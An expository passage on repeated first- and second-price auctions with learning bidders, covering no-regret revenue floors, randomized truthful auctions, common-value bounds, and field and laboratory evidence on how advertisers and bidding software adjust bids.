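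Suppose two bidders value the item at 10 and both bid 0. Each wins half the time and earns 5 on average, but a bid of 1 would earn 9. Bidding 0 earns less on average than bidding 1 whatever the rival has done, so mean-based bidders soon almost stop bidding 0. Once nobody bids 0, bidding 1 earns less than bidding 2, and so on for higher bids.

Bids stop rising just below the bidders' value. If two bidders with a value of 10 both bid 8, each earns 1 on average and would earn the same by bidding 9. With three such bidders, each earns only 2/3 on average when all bid 8, and would earn 1 by bidding 9.

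| Bidders with the highest value | Where mean-based bidding leads | Long-run average price |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | To a Nash equilibrium, in both the share of rounds and the bidders' current bid probabilities | v2 − 1 |
| Two | To a Nash equilibrium in almost all rounds, but current bid probabilities may keep jumping | v2 − 1 or v2 − 2 |
| One | Possibly never to a Nash equilibrium | No general result |

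When two bidders share the highest value, the price can differ between algorithms, and even between runs of the same algorithm. Competition from a third bidder whose value is one below theirs removes the lower price.

In the example for a single top bidder, the three bidders have values of 10, 7 and 7, and all use Follow the Leader. The first bidder always bids 7. The other two bid 6 and 1, then 1 and 6, then 1 and 1, and repeat. In every third round the first bidder could have won with a bid of 2, so that round's bids are not an equilibrium. She stays at 7 because it earns her 3 every round, while a bid of 2 would earn 8 in one round out of three, or about 2.67 per round on average.

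The seller collects v2 in every round of this example, although the bids never settle permanently at an equilibrium. Deng and colleagues report that multiplicative weights can also fail to settle at an equilibrium when only one bidder has the highest value. Their theorems do not cover the seller's revenue in such cases, and Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem applies only if the frequencies of the bids settle.

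The time the climb takes is also unknown. With three bidders and a highest value of 10, the proof's bound on that time grows at least 240-fold with each step up the scale, which makes it far too large to be useful.

### Adding random sales to a truthful auction

A second-price seller can help the losing bidder learn by adding some randomness to the auction. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, show that Beth's problem arises with multiplicative weights in nearly every truthful auction without randomness, not only the second-price auction. The exception is when the losing bidder's learning rate is much higher than the winner's, so that Beth learns to bid 0.5 in the short time before Ann stops making low bids. The seller cannot choose the bidders' learning rates, though, and a reserve price does not solve the problem either.

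Aggarwal and colleagues' remedy is a strictly truthful auction, in which bidding one's value is better than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is often only as good as other bids. A simple strictly truthful auction picks one bidder at random and offers her the item at a random price between 0 and 1, which she accepts if her bid is at least that high. If Beth values the item at 0.50 but bids 0.40, she misses a profitable purchase whenever she is picked and the price falls between the two, even if Ann always bids above 0.50. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based bidders learn to bid truthfully in any strictly truthful auction, whatever their learning rates.

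This auction would earn the seller only about 0.31 per round from Ann and Beth, and it sometimes sells to Beth. But if the seller uses it in only a small fraction q of rounds and a second-price auction in the rest, the mixture is still strictly truthful.

Choosing q involves a trade-off. Over T rounds, the random sales cost the seller about qT. But the rarer they are, the longer bidders take to learn, which is about √T/q rounds with the usual learning rate. The total loss is roughly

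qT + √T/q,

which is smallest when q is T^(−1/4) and is then about T^(3/4). Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no truthful auction that stays the same throughout can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

The seller loses less revenue by changing the auction once than by using one fixed mixture throughout. Over T rounds, she uses the strictly truthful auction for roughly the first √T, until bidders have learned, and then a plain second-price auction. Her loss is then about √T, and no schedule of truthful auctions fixed in advance does much better. Over 100 million rounds, the loss is on the order of ten thousand rounds' revenue with a single switch, compared with a million with a fixed mixture.

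The seller must set the date of the switch in advance, because bidders might otherwise change their bids to influence it. The results also assume that bidders never bid above their values and learn after each round what every possible bid would have earned. The seller in this model only tries to recover v2, not to exploit the software for more.

### Values and bidder numbers that keep changing

When market conditions change, bidders in a first-price auction have to adjust their strategies and lag behind the changes, whereas bidders in a second-price auction can keep bidding their true values. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2026), in *Time-Varyingness in Auction Breaks Revenue Equivalence*, show that this lag can benefit either the seller or the bidders.

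In the main model, all bidders' values are uniformly distributed over a range whose lowest point and width both change. The best first-price bid depends on the lowest point, which bidders have to estimate. They keep adjusting their estimate in the direction that would earn them more. They adjust it more slowly when the range is wide, because a small change in a bid then has less effect on the chance of winning.

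Suppose two bidders' values lie between 0 and 1 half the time and between 1 and 4 the other half, and that these ranges alternate too fast for the bidders' estimate of the lowest point to move much. The lowest point averages 0.5, but the estimate settles near 0.25 because bidders adjust it downwards faster than upwards. They therefore bid too little on average, and the seller earns about 1.04 per round in a first-price auction, compared with 1.17 in a second-price auction. If the ranges are instead 1 to 2 and 0 to 3, the estimate settles near 0.75, and the seller earns about 1.29 in a first-price auction and still 1.17 in a second-price auction. In general, the seller earns less in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction if ranges with higher lowest points are wider, and more if they are narrower.

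*Payoff and Revenue Inequivalence in Repeated Auction with Time-Varying Number of Bidders*, by the same researchers, keeps the distribution of values fixed and varies the number of bidders. For a broad class of distributions, however the number of bidders changes, a bidder earns a lower average profit in first-price auctions than by bidding truthfully in second-price auctions. The seller may earn more or less than in the second-price auctions.

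Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the number of bidders alternates quickly between two and ten. In equilibrium they would bid 50% of value when there are two bidders and 90% when there are ten. Under the learning rule they bid about 73% in both cases. The seller earns 0.49 instead of 0.33 with two bidders, and 0.66 instead of 0.82 with ten, so average revenue is the same. But a bidder who takes part in every round earns about 0.057 per round instead of 0.088, because she overpays in the two-bidder rounds, where she would otherwise make most of her profit.

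Both papers assume that second-price bidders bid their values. Software like Beth's might not, but it is more likely to learn to bid this way in a changing market, where the bidder with the lower value sometimes has a chance to win.

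## Revenue when bidders are unsure of the value

The 26% floor for low-regret bidders applies to a first-price auction in which values never change. In many auctions, values do change: an advertiser may know what today's visitor is worth to her but face a different visitor tomorrow, or all the advertisers may be unsure what a visitor is worth until the visitor buys something. First-price auctions guarantee some revenue in both cases, but how much depends heavily on how well the bidders use what they know. If two bidders share an uncertain value that averages 0.5, the seller is guaranteed 0.167 per round when they bid as in static equilibrium, but only 0.047 when they merely have low regret.

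### Private values that change every round

Suppose first that each bidder knows her own value in every round, but that the value is drawn at random each time. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, treat each possible value as a separate bidder. If Ann's value is 4 or 10 with equal probability, they replace her with two bidders, one who always values the item at 4 and one at 10, and a coin toss decides which of them takes part in a round. Each of the two keeps her own regret low and needs to observe only her own utility. In practice, this describes one bidder who runs a separate copy of her bidding software for each value.

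If every copy has low regret, the record of play approaches a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution of bidding rules, where a rule gives a bid for each value, such that for every bidder, every value v she might have and every fixed bid b′,

her average utility when her value is v ≥ her average utility when her value is v and she always bids b′.

The averages are taken over the rules and the rivals' values. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium satisfies the same inequality, but in equilibrium the bidders choose their rules independently. Here the rules can be correlated, so that everyone bids low in some rounds and high in others.

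The proof relies on bidders choosing their rules before the values are drawn. The values in the rounds with a particular combination of rules are therefore a random sample from the true distribution. If the combination keeps recurring, the sample converges to that distribution, and if it does not, its share of all rounds tends to zero.

In a first-price auction, the winner's value then averages at least 63% of the expected highest value, the same bound as in equilibrium. This may take a very long time. With two bidders, ten possible values and ten possible bids, there are 10^20 combinations of bidding rules, and the proven upper bound on the number of rounds needed for an error of 0.1 exceeds 10^29. The result also implies little about revenue, because the winner may keep most of the value.

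### A revenue bound for equilibrium bidders

The best general revenue guarantee is for equilibrium. *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* (Hartline, Hoy and Taggart, 2014) proves that in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium, a first-price auction with suitable reserve prices earns at least 32% of the revenue of the best possible auction, provided bidders' values are independent. The values may come from different distributions. Each bidder's reserve is the price a seller would set if that bidder were the only customer, which is 1/2 for a value spread evenly between 0 and 1.

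The proof starts from a trade-off. Let u be the average utility of a bidder with value v, and let T be the average of the highest rival bid. Any bid that wins with probability x must be at least v − u/x, because a lower one would earn her more than u. Averaging this over x from u/v to 1 gives

T ≥ v − u + u ln(u/v), so u + T ≥ v + u ln(u/v) ≥ (1 − 1/e) v.

The last expression is about 0.63v. Either the bidder earns a lot or her rivals bid high. If her rivals bid high, revenue is also high, because the seller collects the highest bid.

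To turn this into a statement about revenue, Hartline, Hoy and Taggart replace each value by its virtual value,

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that the value is at most v and f is its density. With a uniform value between 0 and 1, φ(v) is 2v − 1. The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that a bidder's average payment in equilibrium equals the average of φ(v) over the rounds she wins, counting the others as zero. The theorem requires φ to rise with v. The reserve is the value at which φ reaches zero, so nobody with a negative virtual value can win.

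The trade-off still holds with φ(v) in place of v, because φ(v) is never larger. Adding it up over the bidders counts revenue twice, once through the winners' virtual values and once through the rivals' bids:

2 × revenue ≥ 0.63 × best possible revenue.

The true worst case lies between 32% and 50%. The 50% comes from an example in which one bidder always values the item at 1, and the other's value is at least 1 and very occasionally enormous. Both bid 1, so the seller earns 1. The seller could earn almost 2 on average by first offering the item to the second bidder at an enormous price and, if refused, offering it to the first at 1. A seller can also do without reserve prices if every bidder faces at least one rival whose values come from the same distribution, but the guarantee then falls to about 21%.

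The trade-off still holds when bidders are only learning, because it compares a bidder's earnings with what she would earn from fixed bids. Myerson's identity may fail, because it requires that a bidder with value 0.8 would not gain by copying everything a bidder with value 0.7 does, and low regret ensures only that she would have gained little by switching to a fixed bid. The 32% figure therefore extends to learning bidders only where there is some other reason to think they reach an equilibrium.

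### When low regret leads to equilibrium

Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, study whether the Bayes-Nash equilibrium is the only Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium. If it is, low-regret bids must end up close to it. For bidders whose values come from the same distribution, they use a linear programme to find the largest average squared distance from the equilibrium bids that low regret permits. With two bidders and grids of up to 21 values and bids, this distance shrinks steadily as the grid gets finer, provided that low values are at least as likely as high ones.

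They then prove that low-regret bids approach equilibrium when low values are strictly more likely than high ones and all bidders use the same rule in any given round, as happens when software trains against copies of itself. The uniform distribution is a borderline case, and the numerical results suggest that bids approach equilibrium there too. The bell-shaped normal distribution does not meet the condition on values.

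The clearest example of why the distribution matters has two bidders who sometimes both bid zero and split the wins. The table compares this with winning every time at the equilibrium bid.

| Probability that a value is at most v | Equilibrium bid | Utility from a certain win at that bid | Average utility when both bid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √v (low values more likely) | v/3 | 2v/3 | v/2 |
| v (uniform) | v/2 | v/2 | v/2 |
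| v² (high values more likely) | 2v/3 | v/3 | v/2 |

When values are mostly high, a bidder earns more in the zero-bid rounds than her equilibrium bid would have earned, so in those rounds she does not regret passing up that bid. Ahunbay and Bichler construct examples in which bidders with high values pool their bids at low prices. They conclude that low regret by itself does not rule out algorithmic collusion in first-price auctions. An algorithm that always bid strictly more for a higher value would remove the problem for any distribution of values, but they know of none that does.

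### A common value that bidders know only in part

Now suppose the item is worth the same to everybody, but some or all bidders do not know how much. Drilling rights are a standard example, since the oil is worth roughly the same to any company. The seller may know from past sales how the value varies, but not what each bidder learns about it before bidding. Economists call what the bidders learn the information structure.

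Revenue can depend a great deal on what bidders know about the value, even in equilibrium. In *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2019) consider a first-price auction with two bidders and a common value v, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| What the bidders know | Equilibrium bids | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both see v | Both bid v | 1/2 |
| One sees v and the other sees nothing | The informed bidder bids v/2, the other bids at random between 0 and 1/2 | 1/3 |
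| One sees v and the other a random lower number, and neither knows which she has seen | Each bids a third of the number she sees | 1/6 |

In the last case, a bidder who sees 0.25 knows the item is worth at least that much, but bidding more would not help her. Her bid of 0.083 wins half the time and earns 0.167 when it does, an average of 0.083 per round. A bid of 1/3 would always win, and the item would be worth 0.417 on average, so she would again earn 0.083 per round.

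The same three economists had proved in 2017 that a first-price seller earns at least this much under any information structure and in any equilibrium. The 2018 draft of *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence* restates the general formula. With N bidders, the minimum revenue is the expected value of the second-highest of N independent draws from the distribution F(v)^(1/N), where F(v) is the probability that the common value is at most v. For the uniform case, this is (N − 1)/(4N − 2), which rises from 1/6 with two bidders towards 1/4 as N grows.

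### Low regret with a common value

This floor assumes that a bidder reconsiders her bid each time she receives information. Bidding software with low regret may only have done as well over all rounds as it would have with any one fixed bid. Zhang calculates the lowest first-price revenue under this weaker condition, again over all information structures.

In Zhang's simplest example, the value v is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two bidders both see it and bid v/3. When the item is worth 1, they tie at 1/3, and each wins half the time. Each therefore earns 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/6 per round, more than any fixed bid would earn.

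| Fixed bid | Result | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only ever ties for worthless items | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1/3 | Wins only worthless items | Below 0 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Wins the worthless items and ties for the valuable ones | 0 |
| Above 1/3 | Wins everything | Below 1/6 |

The seller collects 1/6 on average for an item worth 1/2 on average. A bidder who considered each round separately would not accept this, because whenever she was about to bid 1/3, she would know that the item was worth 1 and that a slightly higher bid would win it every time. A fixed bid is a poor alternative because it also buys the worthless items. Software that uses information related to the value, as many advertising systems do, falls between the two standards, and so does the revenue it guarantees.

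### Why the worst case has everyone bidding alike

The bids of v/3 illustrate the condition, but revenue can be even lower. To find the minimum, Zhang first shows that it is enough to consider cases in which all bidders make the same bid.

Any pattern of bids that leaves nobody with regret can be modified by picking one bidder at random in each round and having everyone bid the highest of her rivals' bids. If the bids were 0.5 and 0.3, both bidders now bid 0.5 or both bid 0.3, each with probability one half, so the price averages 0.4 instead of 0.5.

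Averaged over the bidders, a fixed bid earns the same after this change as before, because its success depends only on the highest rival bid. But the bidders as a group now profit more, because they pay less for an item that is worth the same whoever wins it. So they have even less reason to switch to a fixed bid, and the seller earns less.

What remains is to decide how low the common bid can go at each value. Each of the N bidders earns

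K = (average value − average revenue) / N.

If everyone bids zero whenever the value is below some threshold t, a bid just above zero wins all of those rounds for almost nothing. A bidder has no regret about not making that bid as long as the items it would win are worth no more than K per round on average, and in the worst case they are worth exactly K. The zero bids come when the value is low because a bidder gains least by outbidding them there.

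Above the threshold, the common bid rises with the value just fast enough to keep every higher fixed bid from earning more than K. With a uniform value it is

(v² − t²) / (2v).

With two bidders, t is 0.673 and K is 0.226. For example, a fixed bid of 0.117 wins whenever the value is below 0.8. The items it wins are worth 0.320 per round on average and cost 0.094, which leaves a profit of 0.226. Every fixed bid up to 0.27, the highest bid either bidder makes, earns the same.

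In this worst case, both bidders bid zero in about two thirds of rounds, and the seller earns 0.5 − 2 × 0.226, or about 0.047. The table compares the two floors for a uniform value.

| Bidders | Floor in equilibrium | Floor with low regret | Share of rounds with zero bids in the low-regret worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.047 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.094 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.222 | 0.145 | 38% |
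| 10 | 0.237 | 0.192 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.242 | 7% |
| Limit | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0% |

Low regret is a weaker assumption than equilibrium, and here it guarantees the seller 72% less revenue with two bidders and 19% less with ten. Zhang proves that with N bidders the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to (log N)/N, because the bidders have to share whatever the seller does not collect. With more bidders, each one's share is smaller, and a bidder whose share is too small would prefer a fixed bid.

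Even in the limit, the seller is sure of only half the average value, and of less if the value varies more. Zhang proves that spreading the value out while keeping its average the same never raises the floor. For two bidders and an average value of 0.5, the low-regret floor is 0.132 if the value is always 0.5, which matches the 26% bound. It is 0.047 if the value is uniform and 0.040 if it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. No other distribution between 0 and 1 with the same average gives a lower floor, so a seller who knows only that the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1 can use 0.040 as her floor.

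### If values differ between bidders

The argument for identical bids fails when bidders value the item differently, because with identical bids the item goes to one of them at random. Revenue may be lower if the item always goes to the bidder who values it most, because the bidders then have more value to share and lower prices are enough to leave them without regret. That bidder can win the item at an otherwise common price by bidding slightly more than the others.

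Zhang still obtains a revenue floor by replacing the average value with the expected highest value when calculating K. For independent uniform values, the floor is about 0.018 with two bidders and 0.14 with ten, compared with 0.333 and 0.82 in the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Zhang leaves open whether revenue can fall this far. The true floor may well be higher if software keeps its regret low for each value separately, as Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos assume, because Zhang's bound compares a bidder's results only with what she would get from a single bid for all her values.

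### Raising the floor with a reserve price

With few bidders, most of the seller's lost revenue comes from rounds in which everyone bids zero and someone gets the item free. A reserve price prevents this. For two bidders and a uniform common value, Zhang finds the following lower bounds on revenue when bidders have low regret.

| Reserve price | Revenue floor | Share of rounds without a sale in the worst case |
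|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.081 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 46% |
| 0.148 | 0.106 | 62% |
| 0.20 | 0.104 | 66% |

At a very low reserve, bidders who would have bid zero mostly bid the reserve instead, so the seller gains a little in almost every round. As the reserve rises, staying out becomes worse for the seller than bidding the reserve, so in the worst case bidders stay out more often. The revenue guarantee is highest at a reserve of about 0.148, where nobody bids exactly the reserve any more. Above that, raising the reserve mainly loses sales.

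The best reserve, 0.148, more than doubles the guaranteed revenue and costs little when bidding is competitive. If both bidders knew the value and bid it, this reserve would lose only the sales at prices below 0.148, which bring in about 0.011 per round.

Setting the reserve too high removes the revenue guarantee. A reserve of 1/2, which is best for two bidders with independent uniform values, guarantees no revenue when the bidders share one uniformly distributed value. A bidder who bought the item at that price in every round would break even on average, so if everyone stays out, nobody has any regret.

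### First-price against second-price and English auctions

If all bidders make the same bid, every standard format earns the same revenue, because the winner pays the tied bid. A bidder who breaks the tie by bidding more pays her own higher bid in a first-price auction, but only the others' bid in a second-price or English auction. Bidding higher in those two formats doesn't raise the price she pays, so identical low bids do not last.

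Those two formats still do not guarantee the seller any revenue, because they have an equilibrium in which one bidder bids very high and the others bid zero. When bidders know their values, economists can dismiss this equilibrium because a bid of zero is dominated.

With a common value, that objection fails. In the uniform example, suppose that one bidder sees v and bids it, while the other knows nothing. Whenever the uninformed bidder wins, she pays exactly what the item is worth, so she earns zero whatever she bids. She can therefore bid zero at no loss, which leaves the seller with no revenue. As Bergemann and colleagues point out, none of her bids is dominated. For example, if the informed bidder bid v²/0.4 instead of v, her only best reply would be 0.4.

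Bergemann and colleagues also compare the formats when each bidder's bid rises with what she learns and good news for one bidder makes good news for the others more likely. Under these assumptions, the first-price, second-price and English auctions all have the same revenue floor in equilibrium, which is 1/6 in the uniform example. Without them, the first-price auction has the highest floor of the three, whether bidders are in equilibrium or only have low regret. For low-regret bidders, Zhang's ranking covers only formats in which a bidder who outbids tied rivals pays either her own bid or theirs. It is not known whether another kind of auction would guarantee the seller more with these bidders.

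## How bidders and bidding software behave in practice

The revenue guarantees assume either that losers raise their bids before winners cut theirs or that bidders have low regret. Field data partly support the low-regret assumption. In one week of bids on Microsoft's search engine Bing, bidders had almost no regret on about 30% of the ads studied, while on the rest they earned up to 40% less than the best fixed bid would have earned. There is much less evidence that losers react faster than winners.

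### What an advertiser can see

Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023), working for Amazon's advertising business, describe in *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* a bidder in an online ad auction who sees neither her rivals' identities nor their bids, both of which change from one auction to the next. She learns the price only if she wins, and she may know that the seller uses a reserve price but not how high it is. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, give anecdotal evidence that search engines change the reserve over time even for an advertiser with no rivals. A losing bidder therefore cannot always tell whether a rival outbid her or her bid fell below the reserve.

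Some sellers tell bidders more. In a first-price auction, the most useful number is the minimum winning price, which is the higher of the top competing bid and the seller's floor price. *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (2021) notes that the seller's platform decides whether to disclose it. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) explains that search engines periodically send advertisers curves that estimate the clicks and costs they would have had at other bids.

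Without such help, a bidder can easily misjudge how often a lower bid would have won. She bids high for promising visitors and low for the others, and her rivals tend to do the same, so her low bids win fairly often, but mostly when competition is weak. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, find this pattern in display advertising. A low bid for a promising visitor would win less often than her record suggests. To learn how often it would win, she has to try different bids for the same kind of visitor.

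### Regret in one week of Bing bids

Measuring a bidder's regret requires knowing her value, which the data do not contain. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, estimate it by trying every possible value and choosing the one that makes her regret smallest relative to her best fixed bid.

For example, suppose that in a first-price auction the highest rival bid is 2 in half of the rounds and 6 in the other half, bids are whole numbers, and ties go to the rival. An advertiser who always bids 5 wins half the time. A bid of 3 would have won the same rounds for less, so she has some regret whatever her value is. With a value of 11, she earns 3 per round on average, while a fixed bid of 3 or 7 would have earned 4. That is a shortfall of 25%, and any other value gives a larger one, so the estimate is a value of 11 and a regret of 25%.

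Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to GSP auctions on Bing. They chose nine accounts in one industry that changed their bids up to several times an hour, and so probably used software. Each account had many listings, each pairing an ad with a keyword and carrying its own bid. In each account, almost 30% of listings either had a shortfall of less than 0.01% or beat every fixed bid. The other 70% had shortfalls spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated values.

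Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that advertisers were still learning how to bid on the listings with high regret. In one example, the advertiser was raising her bid during the week. Braverman and colleagues describe the Bing bids as largely consistent with no-regret learning, which seems generous. If the 70% averaged a shortfall of 20%, the average over all listings was about 14%. If values stayed constant, the true average was at least that high, because the method always picks the most favourable value.

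Shortfalls of this size would considerably weaken the first-price revenue floor. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1, and each earns at least a share 1 − δ of what her best fixed bid would have earned. The steps that led to the 26% floor then give

revenue ≥ 1 − 2(1 − δ) e^(2δ − 1).

| Shortfall δ | Revenue floor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 |
| 14% | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |

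At 50%, both bidders can bid zero in every round, because each then wins half the time and earns half of what she would have earned by bidding one cent. Bing's GSP auctions have no such revenue guarantee, so these figures apply only to a first-price seller whose bidders did equally well.

### Regret when the values are known

In a laboratory, the researcher assigns the bidders' values and can measure regret directly. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, use an experiment in which 120 people, in groups of five, bid for five ad positions. An auction ran every second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. Each player drew a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Half of the groups played under GSP rules and half under VCG rules.

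Bids never settled, and players changed them more often as the game went on. This happened even under VCG rules when players knew their values, which made truthful bidding a dominant strategy. Regret fell over time, but in the second half of the game players as a group still earned 10–20% less than their best fixed bids would have earned them.

Losses varied widely around the average. Players with the highest value lost less than 6%, and those with the lowest lost more than 50%. Low-value players would have done best by accepting a poor position, but they kept trying to win a better one and bid too much. Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so the difference cannot come from the players' education or character.

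Despite this regret, revenue matched or exceeded the theoretical prediction, because the low-value players' high bids pushed up the prices that others paid. The size of a bidder's regret is therefore a poor guide to revenue unless one also knows whether she bid too much or too little. The low-value players behaved rather like impatient losers, except that they bid above their values.

Nisan and Noti then tested how well a researcher could infer players' values from their bids alone. Estimates that assumed low regret were at least as accurate as those that assumed equilibrium, even under VCG rules, where the equilibrium prediction is strongest. Both kinds of estimate had large errors for low-value players.

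### Which model predicts bids better

Researchers can also test a model of bidding by how well it forecasts bids. Noti and Syrgkanis used two weeks of data on 13 popular Bing keywords, covering several thousand advertisers and millions of auctions. They had estimates of the clicks and cost each advertiser would have had at twelve multiples of her actual bid, from 0.1 to 5.

They compared two main kinds of bidder. A best-response bidder makes whatever bid would have been most profitable in the previous hour. A learning bidder moves only part of the way, for instance by the rule

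next bid = current bid + η × (rise in profit per unit of extra bid),

where η measures how strongly she reacts. This is online gradient ascent, one of the standard low-regret methods. For each advertiser, Noti and Syrgkanis estimated a value and an η from the early data and predicted the later bids.

The learning model predicted bids better than the best-response model. It did about as well as standard machine-learning forecasts in stable conditions, and significantly better when the market changed between the early and later data. Its forecasts improved further when it allowed advertisers to value views as well as clicks. If they do, a researcher who counts only clicks may wrongly treat a sensible high bid as a sign of regret.

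These results favour gradual learning over instant best responses, but they do not show that regret was low. The sample also leaves out advertisers who never won the top position and those active for fewer than 100 hours. This excludes some of the most persistent losers, and a revenue floor depends heavily on bidders who lose. Zhang cites later work by Lomys and Magnolfi (2024) that builds on the same assumption, estimating bidders' values under no-regret restrictions instead of equilibrium.

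### The move to first-price display auctions

Exchanges that sell display advertising, such as banners on web pages, mostly used second-price auctions until a few years ago. Google switched to first-price auctions in 2019, and others did so around the same time. One reason was header bidding, in which a website asks several exchanges for bids at once. This did not work well with second-price rules. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that some exchanges kept the second-price format and that the choice was still debated.

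The switch to first-price auctions shows how quickly bidders adjust, because they had to stop bidding their values and start shading their bids. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021), by Goke and colleagues, uses the fact that publishers on one exchange switched at different times. The price per ad jumped immediately after the switch. According to Alcobendas and Zeithammer, it returned to its old level after about 60 days, which Goke and colleagues attributed to bidders gradually learning to shade their bids.

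Alcobendas and Zeithammer found a similar revenue path on another platform, which switched to first-price auctions in early 2019. They compared a large American website with foreign sites of the same publisher that still used second-price auctions. The American site's revenue was above the predicted level for about four weeks, although the difference was statistically significant only in weeks two and three. From about week five there was no difference.

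They then examined whether bidders had learned, using 19 million bids that four large firms placed on behalf of advertisers. The bids were for 11 ads that ran from a month before the switch to three months after it. The average bid fell by only about 5%, and the average price paid rose by about 34%.

To judge whether 5% was enough, they ask how much a visitor must be worth to justify a bid. Let G(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins. A bidder with value x who prefers b to a lower bid b − s must have

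G(b) (x − b) > G(b − s) (x − b + s),

which gives

x > b + s × G(b − s) / [G(b) − G(b − s)].

Suppose that in a first-price auction a bid of 50 cents wins 6% of the time and a bid of 40 cents would win 4%. Bidding 50 cents is then better than bidding 40 only if the bidder's value is above 50 + 10 × 4/2 = 70 cents. If she bid 55 cents under the earlier second-price rules, when it was best to bid her value, then her value is 55 cents and she is now bidding too much.

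On the average ad, firms bid as if the switch had raised their values by at least 30%. This figure did not trend downward, and bids on about three quarters of the ads were still too high after three months. Alcobendas and Zeithammer rule out steadily rising values as the cause and think risk aversion is an unlikely explanation for automated bidders. They cannot rule out that the firms gave too little attention to ads that were already running.

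Revenue must therefore have returned to its old level for other reasons. These firms may have bid lower on new ads, or other bidders may have adjusted or left. The 11 ads are not typical of the market, because most ads run for less time and many bidders are smaller.

If bidders bid their values before the switch, revenue at that time was about equal to the second-price benchmark. After the switch, revenue rose above this level and then fell back to it, which is consistent with a floor at v2. But bids reached that level from above, so the episode does not test whether losers would push the price up from a low start. A one-month trial of first-price rules would have shown sellers a revenue gain that soon disappeared.

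### Whether losers react before winners

None of these field studies compares how quickly losers raise their bids with how quickly winners cut theirs. The overpriced ads suggest that some winners are slow to cut their bids, which is half of what the guarantee needs, but they don't show how soon losers respond. The software that cut winning bids on Overture is a clear counterexample. The main support for the general claim is still Hoy and colleagues' anecdotal evidence about advertisers.

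A laboratory experiment gives some indirect evidence. In *Individual Behavior of First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Neugebauer and Selten, 2002), 174 students each bid in 100 first-price auctions against computerised rivals that bid at random between 0 and 100. The item was always worth 100 to the student, and the experiment varied what students learned after each auction.

| What the student learned | Losers who raised / cut their bid | Winners who cut / raised their bid | Average bid against four rivals |
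|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether she won | 60% / 29% | 60% / 25% | 76.9 |
| Also the highest rival bid, but only if she lost | 65% / 22% | 59% / 27% | 85.8 |
| Also the highest rival bid, always | 62% / 24% | 63% / 27% | 74.3 |

Most bid changes went in the direction that the rules of Hoy and colleagues require, though about a quarter went the other way. Random bids would produce some of this pattern, because a low bid is more likely both to lose and to be followed by a higher one. Neugebauer and Selten corrected for this by shuffling the order of the rivals' bids and found that 92% of students still followed the pattern more often than chance would explain.

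The evidence for the rule about timing is weaker. When students knew only whether they had won, which is all the rules require a bidder to know, winners cut their bids as readily as losers raised theirs. Losers were significantly more responsive than winners only when losers learned the winning bid and winners did not learn the runner-up's. In that case a loser knew exactly what she should have bid, but a winner had to guess how much she had overpaid.

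This was also the only version in which students typically bid more than the risk-neutral equilibrium, which is 80 against four rivals. Laboratory auctions usually use this version, so feedback may explain part of the overbidding that Cox and colleagues attributed mainly to risk aversion. A first-price seller who tells only the losers the price might also receive higher bids.

The experiment does not show whether winners would lower their bids before losers raised theirs in a real market. Each student played alone against random bids, so no winner lowered her bid while a human rival was waiting to raise hers. Students could also freely change their bids after every auction. An advertiser with hundreds of campaigns may attend to the failing ones first, which the experiment did not test.

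### Software that learns only from its own bids

Bidding software raises the question of feedback again. One widely studied method is Q-learning, which keeps a score Q(b) for each possible bid. It usually makes the bid with the highest score and sometimes tries another at random. After an auction that earns a profit of u, it updates the score of the bid it used:

new Q(b) = (1 − w) × old Q(b) + w × (u + d × highest current score),

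where w is the speed of learning and d the weight on future profit. The other scores stay as they were.

Banchio and Skrzypacz's *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) simulates two bidding algorithms with equal, constant values. When both values are 1, bids in first-price auctions fall over time to an average of 0.24, whereas in equilibrium both would bid about 1. Bids in second-price auctions end up much higher than 0.24.

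They trace the difference to what happens when one bidder experiments. Suppose both bid 0.24 and share the wins, so that each earns 0.38 on average. In a second-price auction, any higher bid wins at 0.24 and earns 0.76, so almost every upward experiment looks successful. In a first-price auction, a higher bid helps only if it is below 0.62, so random experiments push bids up less often. Very low bids still do not last, because experiments from that level can only raise them.

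Bids in first-price auctions rose to highly competitive levels when Banchio and Skrzypacz told the bidding software the lowest bid that would have won. The software could then calculate what every bid would have earned and update all its scores at once, so it no longer had to find by trial and error the slightly higher bid that would have won every auction.

The low bids do not contradict the 26% floor, because the bidders have high regret. If both always bid 0.24, each earns half what she would have earned with a slightly higher fixed bid. Q-learning that updates only the value of the bid it used does not guarantee low regret against a rival who is also learning.

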